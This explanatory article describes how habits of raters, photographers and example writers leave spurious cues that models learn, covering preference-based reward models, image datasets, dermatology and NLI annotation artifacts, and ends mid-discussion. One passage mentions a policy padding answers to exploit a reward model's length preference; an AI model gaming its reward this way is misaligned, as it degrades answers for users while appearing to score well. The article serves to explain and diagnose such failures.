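# How the habits of people who produce training and feedback data become shortcuts that models learn

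## Who produces training data, and when a habit becomes a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to pick up rules that work on their training data but fail when conditions change. Many of these rules come from the habits of the people who took the photographs, wrote the example answers or chose between two replies. Photographers tend to put an animal in the middle of the frame, for example, and a judge in a hurry may choose the longer reply. These habits leave regularities in the data, and a model can learn those instead of what its makers wanted to teach.

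Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can learn shortcuts from people's habits at two stages of training, when they imitate text that people chose or wrote and when their makers train them toward answers that people preferred.

### The people behind the data

A data producer is anyone whose choices shape a dataset. Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from people who never meant to produce training data, and the model's makers decide which text to keep. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the corpus holds more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The company crawled the web, bought licences, acquired physical texts, used chats from users who allowed it and added text generated by other models. Technical documentation, open-source software,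 reference works and mathematics sites are prominent in the crawled data.

Nobody reads 10 trillion tokens, so the people who select training material use rules to decide which sites a crawler visits, which duplicates to drop and which pages a classifier keeps. A classifier that has learned someone's taste applies it to every page. Anthropic (2026) lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

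Other people write examples to order. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI to do their own jobs, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya, who took contract work from Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work. In such cases, the data carries another model's habits.

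Raters judge models' outputs. On her second project, Katya assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English, for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Raters often compare outputs. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the *Guardian*'s account of a worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's Gemini, who would see a prompt and two sample responses, choose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rate it for violations. Ordinary users also contribute, through feedback buttons and their chats. Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

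### From written examples to a trained policy

After a model has learned to continue text, developers teach it to answer prompts, starting with supervised examples. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer that someone wrote or approved, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. Training doesn't separate the substance of an answer from the writer's mannerisms, so if most writers open by restating the question, the model will too.

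A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one the rater chose. A large dataset of such pairs can come from a small number of people. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two of these datasets, one with 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users and the other with 137,000 pairs from about 770. That averages about 41 pairs per person in the first and 178 in the second, so one person's quirk can recur in dozens or hundreds of records.

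Since raters can't judge every answer a model will ever produce, developers train a reward model on the pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that stands in for human judgement. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out in this form:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

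Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. P depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores 1 point higher than B, and about 88% when A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs.

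The formula includes the prompt and the answers, but not who the rater was, how long they had been rating, or which answer they saw first. Any regularity in the raters' choices therefore ends up in the scores as if it were a property of the answers.

The last step uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward answers with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. They use the same formula and pairs, so they also pass on the raters' habits.

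### Habits, noise and shortcuts

People also make random mistakes, which matter much less than habits. Suppose one click in ten lands on the wrong answer at random. A feature that would have gone with the chosen answer 70% of the time now goes with it 66% of the time, and a feature unrelated to the choice stays at 50%. Such noise weakens correlations without creating new ones, and its effect on any average shrinks as the data grows. A habit pushes the same way each time, so ten times as many records from the same people will contain the same push ten times as often. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear even when a very large dataset grows by several orders of magnitude.

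A label is whatever a record gives as the right answer, such as the species in a photograph or the winner of a preference pair. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what people want the label to measure. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious cue and fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. A dataset can contain many spurious cues without every model trained on it learning the corresponding shortcuts.

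In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. At least three rules would have fitted the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images marked shape as the rule the researchers intended. The standard check would not have caught the error, because developers normally test a model on held-back items from the same source, and those items share the layout.

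A habit becomes a shortcut when it leaves a pattern in the data that correlates with the label, the pattern is easier to learn than the property people wanted the model to learn, and the correlation no longer holds when the model is used.

The need for correlation rules out many habits. If every writer opens with the same greeting, the greeting appears in chosen and rejected answers alike and a reward model can't use it to separate them. (A policy that imitates those writers will still copy it.)

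Models can also rely too heavily on a feature because it is easy to learn, even when another feature predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial datasets with two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but took up more of the input. When the less reliable feature was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times relative to the core one, networks relied on it too heavily. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. A standard image network showed the same bias when the less reliable feature was the colour of a large circle and the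 more reliable one was the colour of a small square.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, put the trade-off into a formula for a simplified network. The cue dominates early training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where α is the share of training items in which the cue agrees with the label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious cue and the core property. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, and the theorem covers only the start of training, so it says which feature comes first and leaves open where training ends up. Still, it makes clear that a weak correlation can be enough if the cue is simple. The two conditions also interact: in the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the true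 label rose.

Relying on the cue may be statistically sound until the correlation breaks in use. Hermann and colleagues note that when the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier gives the shortcut feature some weight, so they measured only the weight beyond that. A proof in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise implies that a model can do better on data like its training data by learning a spurious correlation. The harm comes when the correlation changes, which tends to happen to reward models in the next stage of training. The policy moves toward whatever scores well, so if the reward model favors length, the policy can score higher by adding a few redundant sentences that don't improve the answer.

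### 650 longer answers in 1,000 pairs

If raters choose the longer answer in 650 of 1,000 preference pairs whose answers always differ in length, a program that picks the longer answer without reading either one will agree with them 65% of the time. That rate is realistic for a surface feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers used list-style formatting, raters had picked that answer 65.5% of the time.

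In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. A reward model that could use only which answer was longer would minimize its loss by scoring the longer one 0.62 points higher. Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for guessing, to about 0.647. The gain is modest, but it is available at once from a feature that takes no understanding to extract. In Fazla and Hashemi's formula, α would be 0.65 and the factor 2α − 1 would be 0.30, so length would dominate early training if it were more than about 3.3 times as strong as the quality that raters were supposed to judge. Whether length is that strong in a real reward model has to be measured, though counting words is certainly simpler than checking whether an argument holds.

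Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 650. Had the raters ignored length, and had length been unrelated to anything they cared about, the count would have landed near 500, give or take 16 or so, assuming that the pairs are independent. (If three prolific raters supplied most of them, the assumption fails, and the figure may describe three people.) But ruling out chance does not establish a habit. Two quite different stories lead to the same count:

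- Raters read everything and judge only how completely each answer deals with the question. The longer answer happens to be the more complete one in 650 pairs.
- Length and quality are unrelated. Raters read both answers in 700 pairs, where the longer one wins half the time, or 350. In the other 300 they pick the longer one without reading.

Any mixture of the two is also possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that length may enter preference data as a correlate of comprehensiveness, which fits the first explanation, but they warn that simple correlations can conflate several features. Under both explanations length is a spurious cue, since nobody asked the raters to reward it, and a reward model that has learned "longer is better" will score padding too highly whichever dataset it was trained on. The two cases need different remedies, however, because removing the influence of length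 from the scores would repair the second dataset but discard real evidence about quality in the first.

A counterfactual pair might show which story is true, whereas more pairs of the same kind would not. The two answers in a counterfactual pair differ in only one feature, so here they would have the same content, with and without padding. The careful readers in the first story would have no reason to favour the padded version, while the raters in the second would still choose it about 65% of the time.

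Ecologists have faced this ambiguity for decades. Their records of plants and animals also come from people with habits, so a map of plant finds reflects both where the plant grows and where botanists walked, often along roads. Ecologists have developed methods for separating the effects of observers' habits from where species actually live. Preference datasets pose a similar enough problem that these methods are worth trying, although some may not work because raters differ from botanists.

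## How photographers' and collectors' conventions enter image data

Most people who photograph a chair center it and stand close enough for it to fill the frame. They shoot it upright and from the front, in a room where chairs normally stand, and don't upload the picture if it comes out blurred or dull. People who build datasets from these pictures add their own preferences when they choose where to look and what to search for. Computer-vision researchers call the photographer's part capture bias, which *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) defines as the combined effect of the device and the collector's preferences for viewpoint, lighting and so on.

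### From framing to spurious cues

If photographers centre both cats and cars, position doesn't help a model tell them apart. A model trained on such pictures may still do badly on a cat at the edge of the frame, because it has seen so few. Position becomes a spurious cue when photographers place different subjects differently, or when the task is to detect whether a picture contains an animal.

The other norms vary with the subject more often. Photographers move in close to fill the frame with a beetle, which blurs the background, while an elephant usually appears with grass and sky around it. Apparent size and a blurred background can then predict the class. People also photograph many objects from a usual angle, such as cars from the side. Objects have usual settings too. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* gives the example of microwaves, which people mostly photograph in kitchens,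 near a fridge, a sink and an oven. A network learning to recognise microwaves can easily learn features of the kitchen as well.

Uploading only the good pictures strengthens the other correlations by removing awkward photographs, such as the microwave on a garage floor, that go against them. In Fazla and Hashemi's formula, this raises α, the cue's agreement with the label. *Wildbook* (Berger-Wolf, Holmberg and colleagues, 2017) describes several layers of this selection in wildlife pictures. People photograph animals that are charismatic or easy to see, then share only some of the pictures, influenced by their idea of beauty and by knowing that others will look.

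### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested for collectors' habits by training a simple classifier to name the dataset an image came from. They trained it on 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets, and it named the right dataset for 39% of new images, against 8% for guessing. Some of this was unsurprising, since one team had wanted city streets and another single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the datasets, and the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset had a strong bias toward side views, and another had a lot of racing cars.

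These differences went along with poorer recognition on other datasets. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars and measured their average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. Average precision was 53.4% on the dataset that supplied the training images and 27.5% on the others.

Datasets have grown enormously since then, and machines can now tell them apart more easily. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, used three collections of web images: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which pair images from the wider web with text. A network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled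 examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than chance on new images, so the real collections must differ systematically.

It's less clear that photographic habit explains the difference. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% accuracy, which suggests that the cue is simple. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found a good candidate in image size. The three collections store images at different typical sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves traces of the original size. When they gave their trained networks meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. An extra resizing step, which blurs the traces, cut accuracy on real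 images from about 85% to about 70%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content, without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. The differences that remained do look like the work of data producers: people, interiors and clothing in CC, product shots in DataComp, and streets and scenery in YFCC. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. But the 47% probably understates them, because a program that groups pictures by content may well separate dogs from buildings before it separates one collector's taste from another's. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, but those features still carry some traces of image size, so 67% is probably too high, and the habits account for something between the two figures.

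The game can't detect a habit that all the collectors share. Torralba and Efros acknowledged that photographers might capture objects in similar ways across datasets. Someone has to take pictures that break a shared habit to reveal it.

### Photographing a chair on its back

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, did this with 5,982 paid workers, who photographed objects in their own homes. A worker picked an object they owned from a short list. An app on their phone then gave them one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. It showed a box turning into the required pose and left the box on the screen, so that the worker could line up the object with it. With very few exceptions, the researchers didn't show workers a picture of the object, to avoid steering them toward one that looked the same. About half of the 95,824 photographs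 survived checking. (Nearly a quarter were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object.)

The researchers tested six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for object recognition, which contains more than a million labelled images. On the 113 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, the networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. People could still recognise about 95% of the objects in the ObjectNet photographs. Retraining the last layer of one network on 64 ObjectNet images per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 50%, which recovered about half of the loss.

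Barbu and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the three things they had varied. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 between camera angles, and using only the better conditions mostly restored accuracy to its usual level. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall drop, because they ranked the rooms separately for each kind of object, with only about 40 images per room. At that sample size, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more between the best and worst rooms.

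Swapping backgrounds isolates one convention more cleanly. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto the backgrounds of other pictures. With the most misleading backgrounds, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the images, including images of objects they recognised in other settings. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

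Camera traps take a picture automatically when an animal moves past, so no photographer frames the shot, but people still choose where to put the cameras. Each camera records the same trees and rocks thousands of times, together with whichever species live there. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found that networks did very well on images from the locations used in training and poorly on images from new ones.

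The ObjectNet gap has since closed. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.8% to 87.1% on ObjectNet for development versions of a Meta model, and about 83% on ImageNet. The two scores cover different sets of classes, so the model isn't necessarily better on the odd photographs, but that difference is unlikely to hide a 40-point gap. The model learned from billions of captioned web images, which include far more ways of photographing a chair than ImageNet does. The developers also countered some of the photographers' habits by cropping training images at random, varying the brightness and flipping some of them left to right, which added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

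That result is good evidence that the best models can now recognise at least household objects despite changes in viewpoint and setting. It is not evidence about changes in an object's position in the image, because ObjectNet's workers kept their objects near the centre.

### Ink beside the mole

Conventions in medical photography can reveal the doctor's judgement. Dermatologists often draw on the skin next to a mole that worries them, or lay a ruler beside it, before they take the picture. The mark or ruler then shows the doctor's suspicion in the image, much as the wording of an example can show that its writer knew the right answer.

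Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA Dermatology*, measured how surgical pen marks affected a commercial network for recognising melanoma. They compared images of each of 130 skin lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without the marks. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

| Version of the image | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
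|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink beside the lesion | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped away | 23 | 3 |

Ink alone more than tripled the false alarms, probably because doctors mark the lesions they suspect, so ink had appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images. Cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked originals, so something else around the moles may also have been misleading, although a tighter view of the lesion may have helped too.

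A model trained on chest X-rays can use the hospital an image came from as a cue for disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, combined images from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. The token therefore gives a network a good deal of information about the chance of pneumonia without any evidence from the lungs. A network that relies on it can score well on new images from the same two systems but do worse at a third, as happened in this study. Saleknia and Sabokrou likewise note that models often fail when they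 move to another hospital or another maker's scanner.

### Anglers, bird names and keen volunteers

Wild animals make up more than a quarter of ImageNet's classes. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 specialists check 13,450 of these animal pictures. In five classes of fish, including tench and sturgeon, 61.6% of the images had people in them, usually anglers holding up a catch. Many of the jellyfish were in aquariums. All the birds labelled "jay" were jays, but 62% were blue jays, a North American species and one of 49 kinds of jay.

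Collectors' habits also affected the labels. The ImageNet team found its pictures by searching the web for a name and then asked people without special training to confirm them. For the black-footed ferret, an endangered and mostly nocturnal animal, 48 of the 50 pictures were mislabeled, and nearly all of those showed pet ferrets indoors. Overall, 12.3% of the wildlife labels were wrong.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found a similar error rate, about 12%, across all of ImageNet's validation images. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and their labels typically came from the search query, even if something else dominated the picture. Correcting the labels raised the scores of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, but those of multimodal language models, which take both images and text, by 5% to 6%. One plausible reason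 is that the ImageNet networks had learned the collectors' mistakes, which the original labels counted as correct. But the people correcting the labels could see other models' predictions, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced them, which may explain part of the larger gain.

iNaturalist records who took each picture, which ImageNet rarely does. Volunteers use the app to upload photographs of living things and help one another identify them. Like the botanists who filled herbaria with pressed plants, they record what they come across and find interesting. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) divided 7.3 million of the plant photographs from western North America according to the recorders' behaviour, then trained a network on each part and tested it on that part and on its counterpart. One division was between "casual" observers, who had fewer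 than 50 confirmed records, and "engaged" ones, who had more than 1,000. Another separated out photographs from the City Nature Challenge, an annual event in late April at which people try to record as many species as they can.

| Training photographs | Test photographs | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Casual observers | Engaged observers | −23.1 |
| Engaged observers | Casual observers | +4.9 |
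| City Nature Challenge | Rest of the year | −17.9 |
| Rest of the year | City Nature Challenge | +1.9 |
| Wilderness | Land heavily altered by people | −35.3 |
| Land heavily altered by people | Wilderness | −11.3 |

Each change is relative to the network's accuracy on new photographs from the part of the data it was trained on. Networks trained on photographs from engaged observers, or from ordinary days, did slightly better on the other group's pictures. If the groups' habits were merely different, accuracy should have fallen in both directions. Sierra and colleagues suggest that casual users photograph common plants that are easy to identify, while the keenest volunteers know which features to show.

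The amount of data is an alternative explanation. The engaged group supplied about 2.3 million usable images and the casual group 660,000. The Challenge yielded about 62 observations per species, compared with 589 for the rest of the year. Land heavily altered by people covers 37% of the region but accounts for 90% of the photographs. Sierra and colleagues say that their method can't identify the cause of a change in accuracy. Their figures establish that it matters a great deal whose photographs a network learns from, but how much of this is due to habit remains open.

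### When the pictures in use follow the same convention

Relying on these conventions is arguably not always a fault. Nearly everyone who uses a fish identification app for anglers will photograph a fish in somebody's hands, so a network that uses hands as a cue loses little. Microwaves are usually in kitchens, so a network that ignored the kitchen would discard useful evidence. Liu and He have results that support this view. They trained networks on each of six image collections and tested every network on all six. On each collection, the best network was the one trained on that collection. A network trained on a mixture, with the same total number of images, had the best average but was never the best on any single collection.

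So a convention is useful information as long as the people taking the pictures keep to it. A developer who relies on one needs to know who will be taking the pictures. The angler's app may fail for a biologist with an underwater camera, and testing it on held-back pictures of anglers wouldn't reveal this. Training on pictures that match the users' habits isn't always best either. In experiments by Sierra and colleagues, a network trained on engaged observers' photographs did better on casual observers' photographs than a network trained on casual observers' photographs did (70.6% against 63.8%, averaged over ecological regions).

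Relying on ink marks to identify melanoma is a problem even when the correlation between the two holds. If a clinic's dermatologist always marks the moles she suspects before they are photographed, the network's measured accuracy may be excellent. But when it flags a mole because of the ink, it is repeating her opinion, and a melanoma she has overlooked will have no ink beside it.

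## How writers' habits give away the label

People who write examples for a dataset often know the label before they start writing. For instance, a dataset's designers might ask a worker for a false statement about a photograph and label whatever the worker writes "false". Most workers have a few favourite ways of making a statement false, and a model can learn to spot those without checking the statement against the photograph.

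Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Paid workers read captions from Flickr and, for each one, wrote a sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (a "neutral" sentence) and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset, extended the procedure to sentences from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

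### "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat"

In one SNLI caption, a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker dropped most of the detail and wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive, that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the false sentence, the worker used "not" and wrote that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

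Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers used the same devices throughout SNLI. To write true sentences, they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral sentences, they added adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives or a clause with "because". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. The word "cat" also suggests a contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Sentence length helps predict the label too, since the median neutral sentence has nine words, while 60% of the true ones have seven or fewer.

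Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits give away by training a simple classifier on the second sentences alone, although the intended task requires both sentences. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Even the words most strongly linked to a label are fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many small clues. The problem extends beyond captions and casual text. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a similar classifier scored 62.6 on a clinical dataset, against 33.3 for the most common label.

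In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets whose sentences were produced in different ways. Where workers wrote the second sentence to fit a label, a model that used only that sentence beat always guessing the most common label by about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI. In five datasets whose workers only judged ready-made pairs, the gain was between 0 and 6.5 points. This suggests that writing to a label accounts for much of the gain, though guessing the most common label already scored higher in most of those five, which left less room for improvement. Templates can produce such cues too, as the gain was 21 points on one dataset that researchers had generated from them.

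Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into an "easy" part, which the simple classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that these models relied heavily on the writers' habits. That is plausible, but sentences that give away their label may also be easier for other reasons.

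Deleting the easy examples can remove these cues but create new ones. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are all true or neutral, and a model can learn that pattern instead. A model also learns things it should know from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. No single example is wrong, but some features appear more often with one label than with others, so Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing those features across the labels.

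### When a few people write most of the examples

Many writers share some habits, such as negating a sentence to make it false, while other habits are particular to one writer. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for personal habits in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (on science) and CommonsenseQA. All their results come from BERT, a language model then close to the best available.

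| | MultiNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share from the five most productive writers | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Recognition score for productive writers | below 0.5 | 0.8 (top writer) | 0.76 to 0.91 |
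| Change on groups of five unseen writers, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

They first added a code identifying its writer to each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, which suggests that writers had personal habits that bore on the answer. The rise on CommonsenseQA was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

A model doesn't normally receive such a code, so Geva and colleagues next tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. They trained it to assign each example to one of the five most productive writers or to "other". The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. A perfect score is 1. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored at least 0.76 for each of the five writers.

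For the third test, the researchers trained the model on questions from everyone except a group of five minor writers, then tested it on those five writers' questions. They compared the result with a random split of the same size, in which the same people wrote both the training and test questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with the random split for all five groups tested. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions, so its exact size means little, but large drops in all five groups are unlikely to be due to chance. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed and varied a lot between repeated runs.

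When Geva and colleagues kept a single productive writer's questions out of the training data, accuracy on those questions fell in about half the cases and rose in others. Some people simply write harder questions, and a model will do badly on those even if it was trained on other questions by the same writer. To separate difficulty from habit, they moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of the held-out writer's questions into the training data, removing other questions to keep its size constant. This should make little difference if the questions were just hard, but accuracy should rise quickly if the model had lacked examples of the writer's habits. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers. The experiment can't show which of a writer's habits the model learned, which might be phrasing, a favourite topic or a way of making up wrong answers.

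On MultiNLI, the same control barely changed accuracy. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size and to the work being spread less unevenly among its writers. Yet a classifier that sees only half of each MultiNLI example can guess the label more than 50% of the time. Nearly all the writers probably use "never" when they need a contradiction, so a model trained on some writers' examples would also learn habits that the rest share.

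Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. This is a good way to find out how a model will do on new users' questions, but it exposes only personal habits, not those that all the writers share.

### Copying the instructions

Shared habits can come from the people who design the task. SNLI's instructions included a worked example about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one put the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became typical of true sentences, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" became typical of neutral ones. Later researchers examined a third of SNLI and found that 81% of the sentences containing "couch" were false ones.

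In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them collections of questions. They identified the most common word pattern in each dataset's instruction examples, such as "how long did". On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the examples that workers then wrote. For questions about how long events last, all three instruction examples began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions. In another dataset, 36% of the instruction examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60% of the workers' examples.

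These averages probably overstate the copying. Some of the patterns are as broad as "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, which is how many English questions begin anyway, and some instructions had only two or three examples. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the students had seen examples and 38% when they hadn't. The pattern for requesting a name appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The experiment was very small, but it is the most direct evidence that examples in the instructions cause the habit.

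When nearly all the questions in a dataset start the same way, such as with "how long", the dataset is narrow, but the shared opening doesn't give away the answers. SNLI's worked example did more harm because it tied a different pattern to each label.

Narrow data can still leave a model weak on other kinds of questions. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets where they tested two sizes of the same model, the smaller one scored about 16% lower on questions without the pattern and the larger about 8% lower. On a seventh, where workers had mostly asked how many yards, points or field goals there were, another model's score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Adding the remaining training questions removed that gap. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different sample from a growing pool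 of varied examples, so that no single pattern dominates.

### The partial-input test and its limits

Gururangan and Poliak and their colleagues all used what researchers call a partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe it in four steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to give the answer, such as the second sentence of a pair.
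2. Delete everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples, and compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label.

If a model scores well with part of the input removed, something in the remaining part predicts the label. Usually this is a cue the writers left, but a capable model may use a better method. Reasoning models often do well on multiple-choice questions when given only the options. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), they sometimes use shallow tricks, such as picking the option that is unlike the others, and sometimes infer the missing question and answer it. The second method takes real knowledge, so a high score no longer proves that a dataset is flawed.

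Low accuracy on part of the input proves even less, because a cue may be visible only in the full input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence of a pair. The two words together determined the label, but neither predicted it alone. A model given both sentences could reach 100% accuracy by using the code, but a test that deleted either sentence would miss the cue.

They also found a natural case in SNLI. A model that used only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard. For instance, it correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction when the extra word was "camera". Several similar training captions describe a child smiling at the camera, so the model could give this answer without knowing what the boy in this caption was doing.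 Nobody can list every such combination in advance, which is one reason to automate the search for unknown cues.

The test also can't show whether a model given the full input uses the cue. To investigate this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose SNLI pairs that a simple model had got right, mostly ones whose second sentence seemed to give away the label. They then rewrote the first sentence of each pair so that the correct label changed. In one pair, a girl walks an ox in a lush green field in the first sentence and rides it in a desert in the second. The edited first sentence put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the second sentence true instead of a contradiction.

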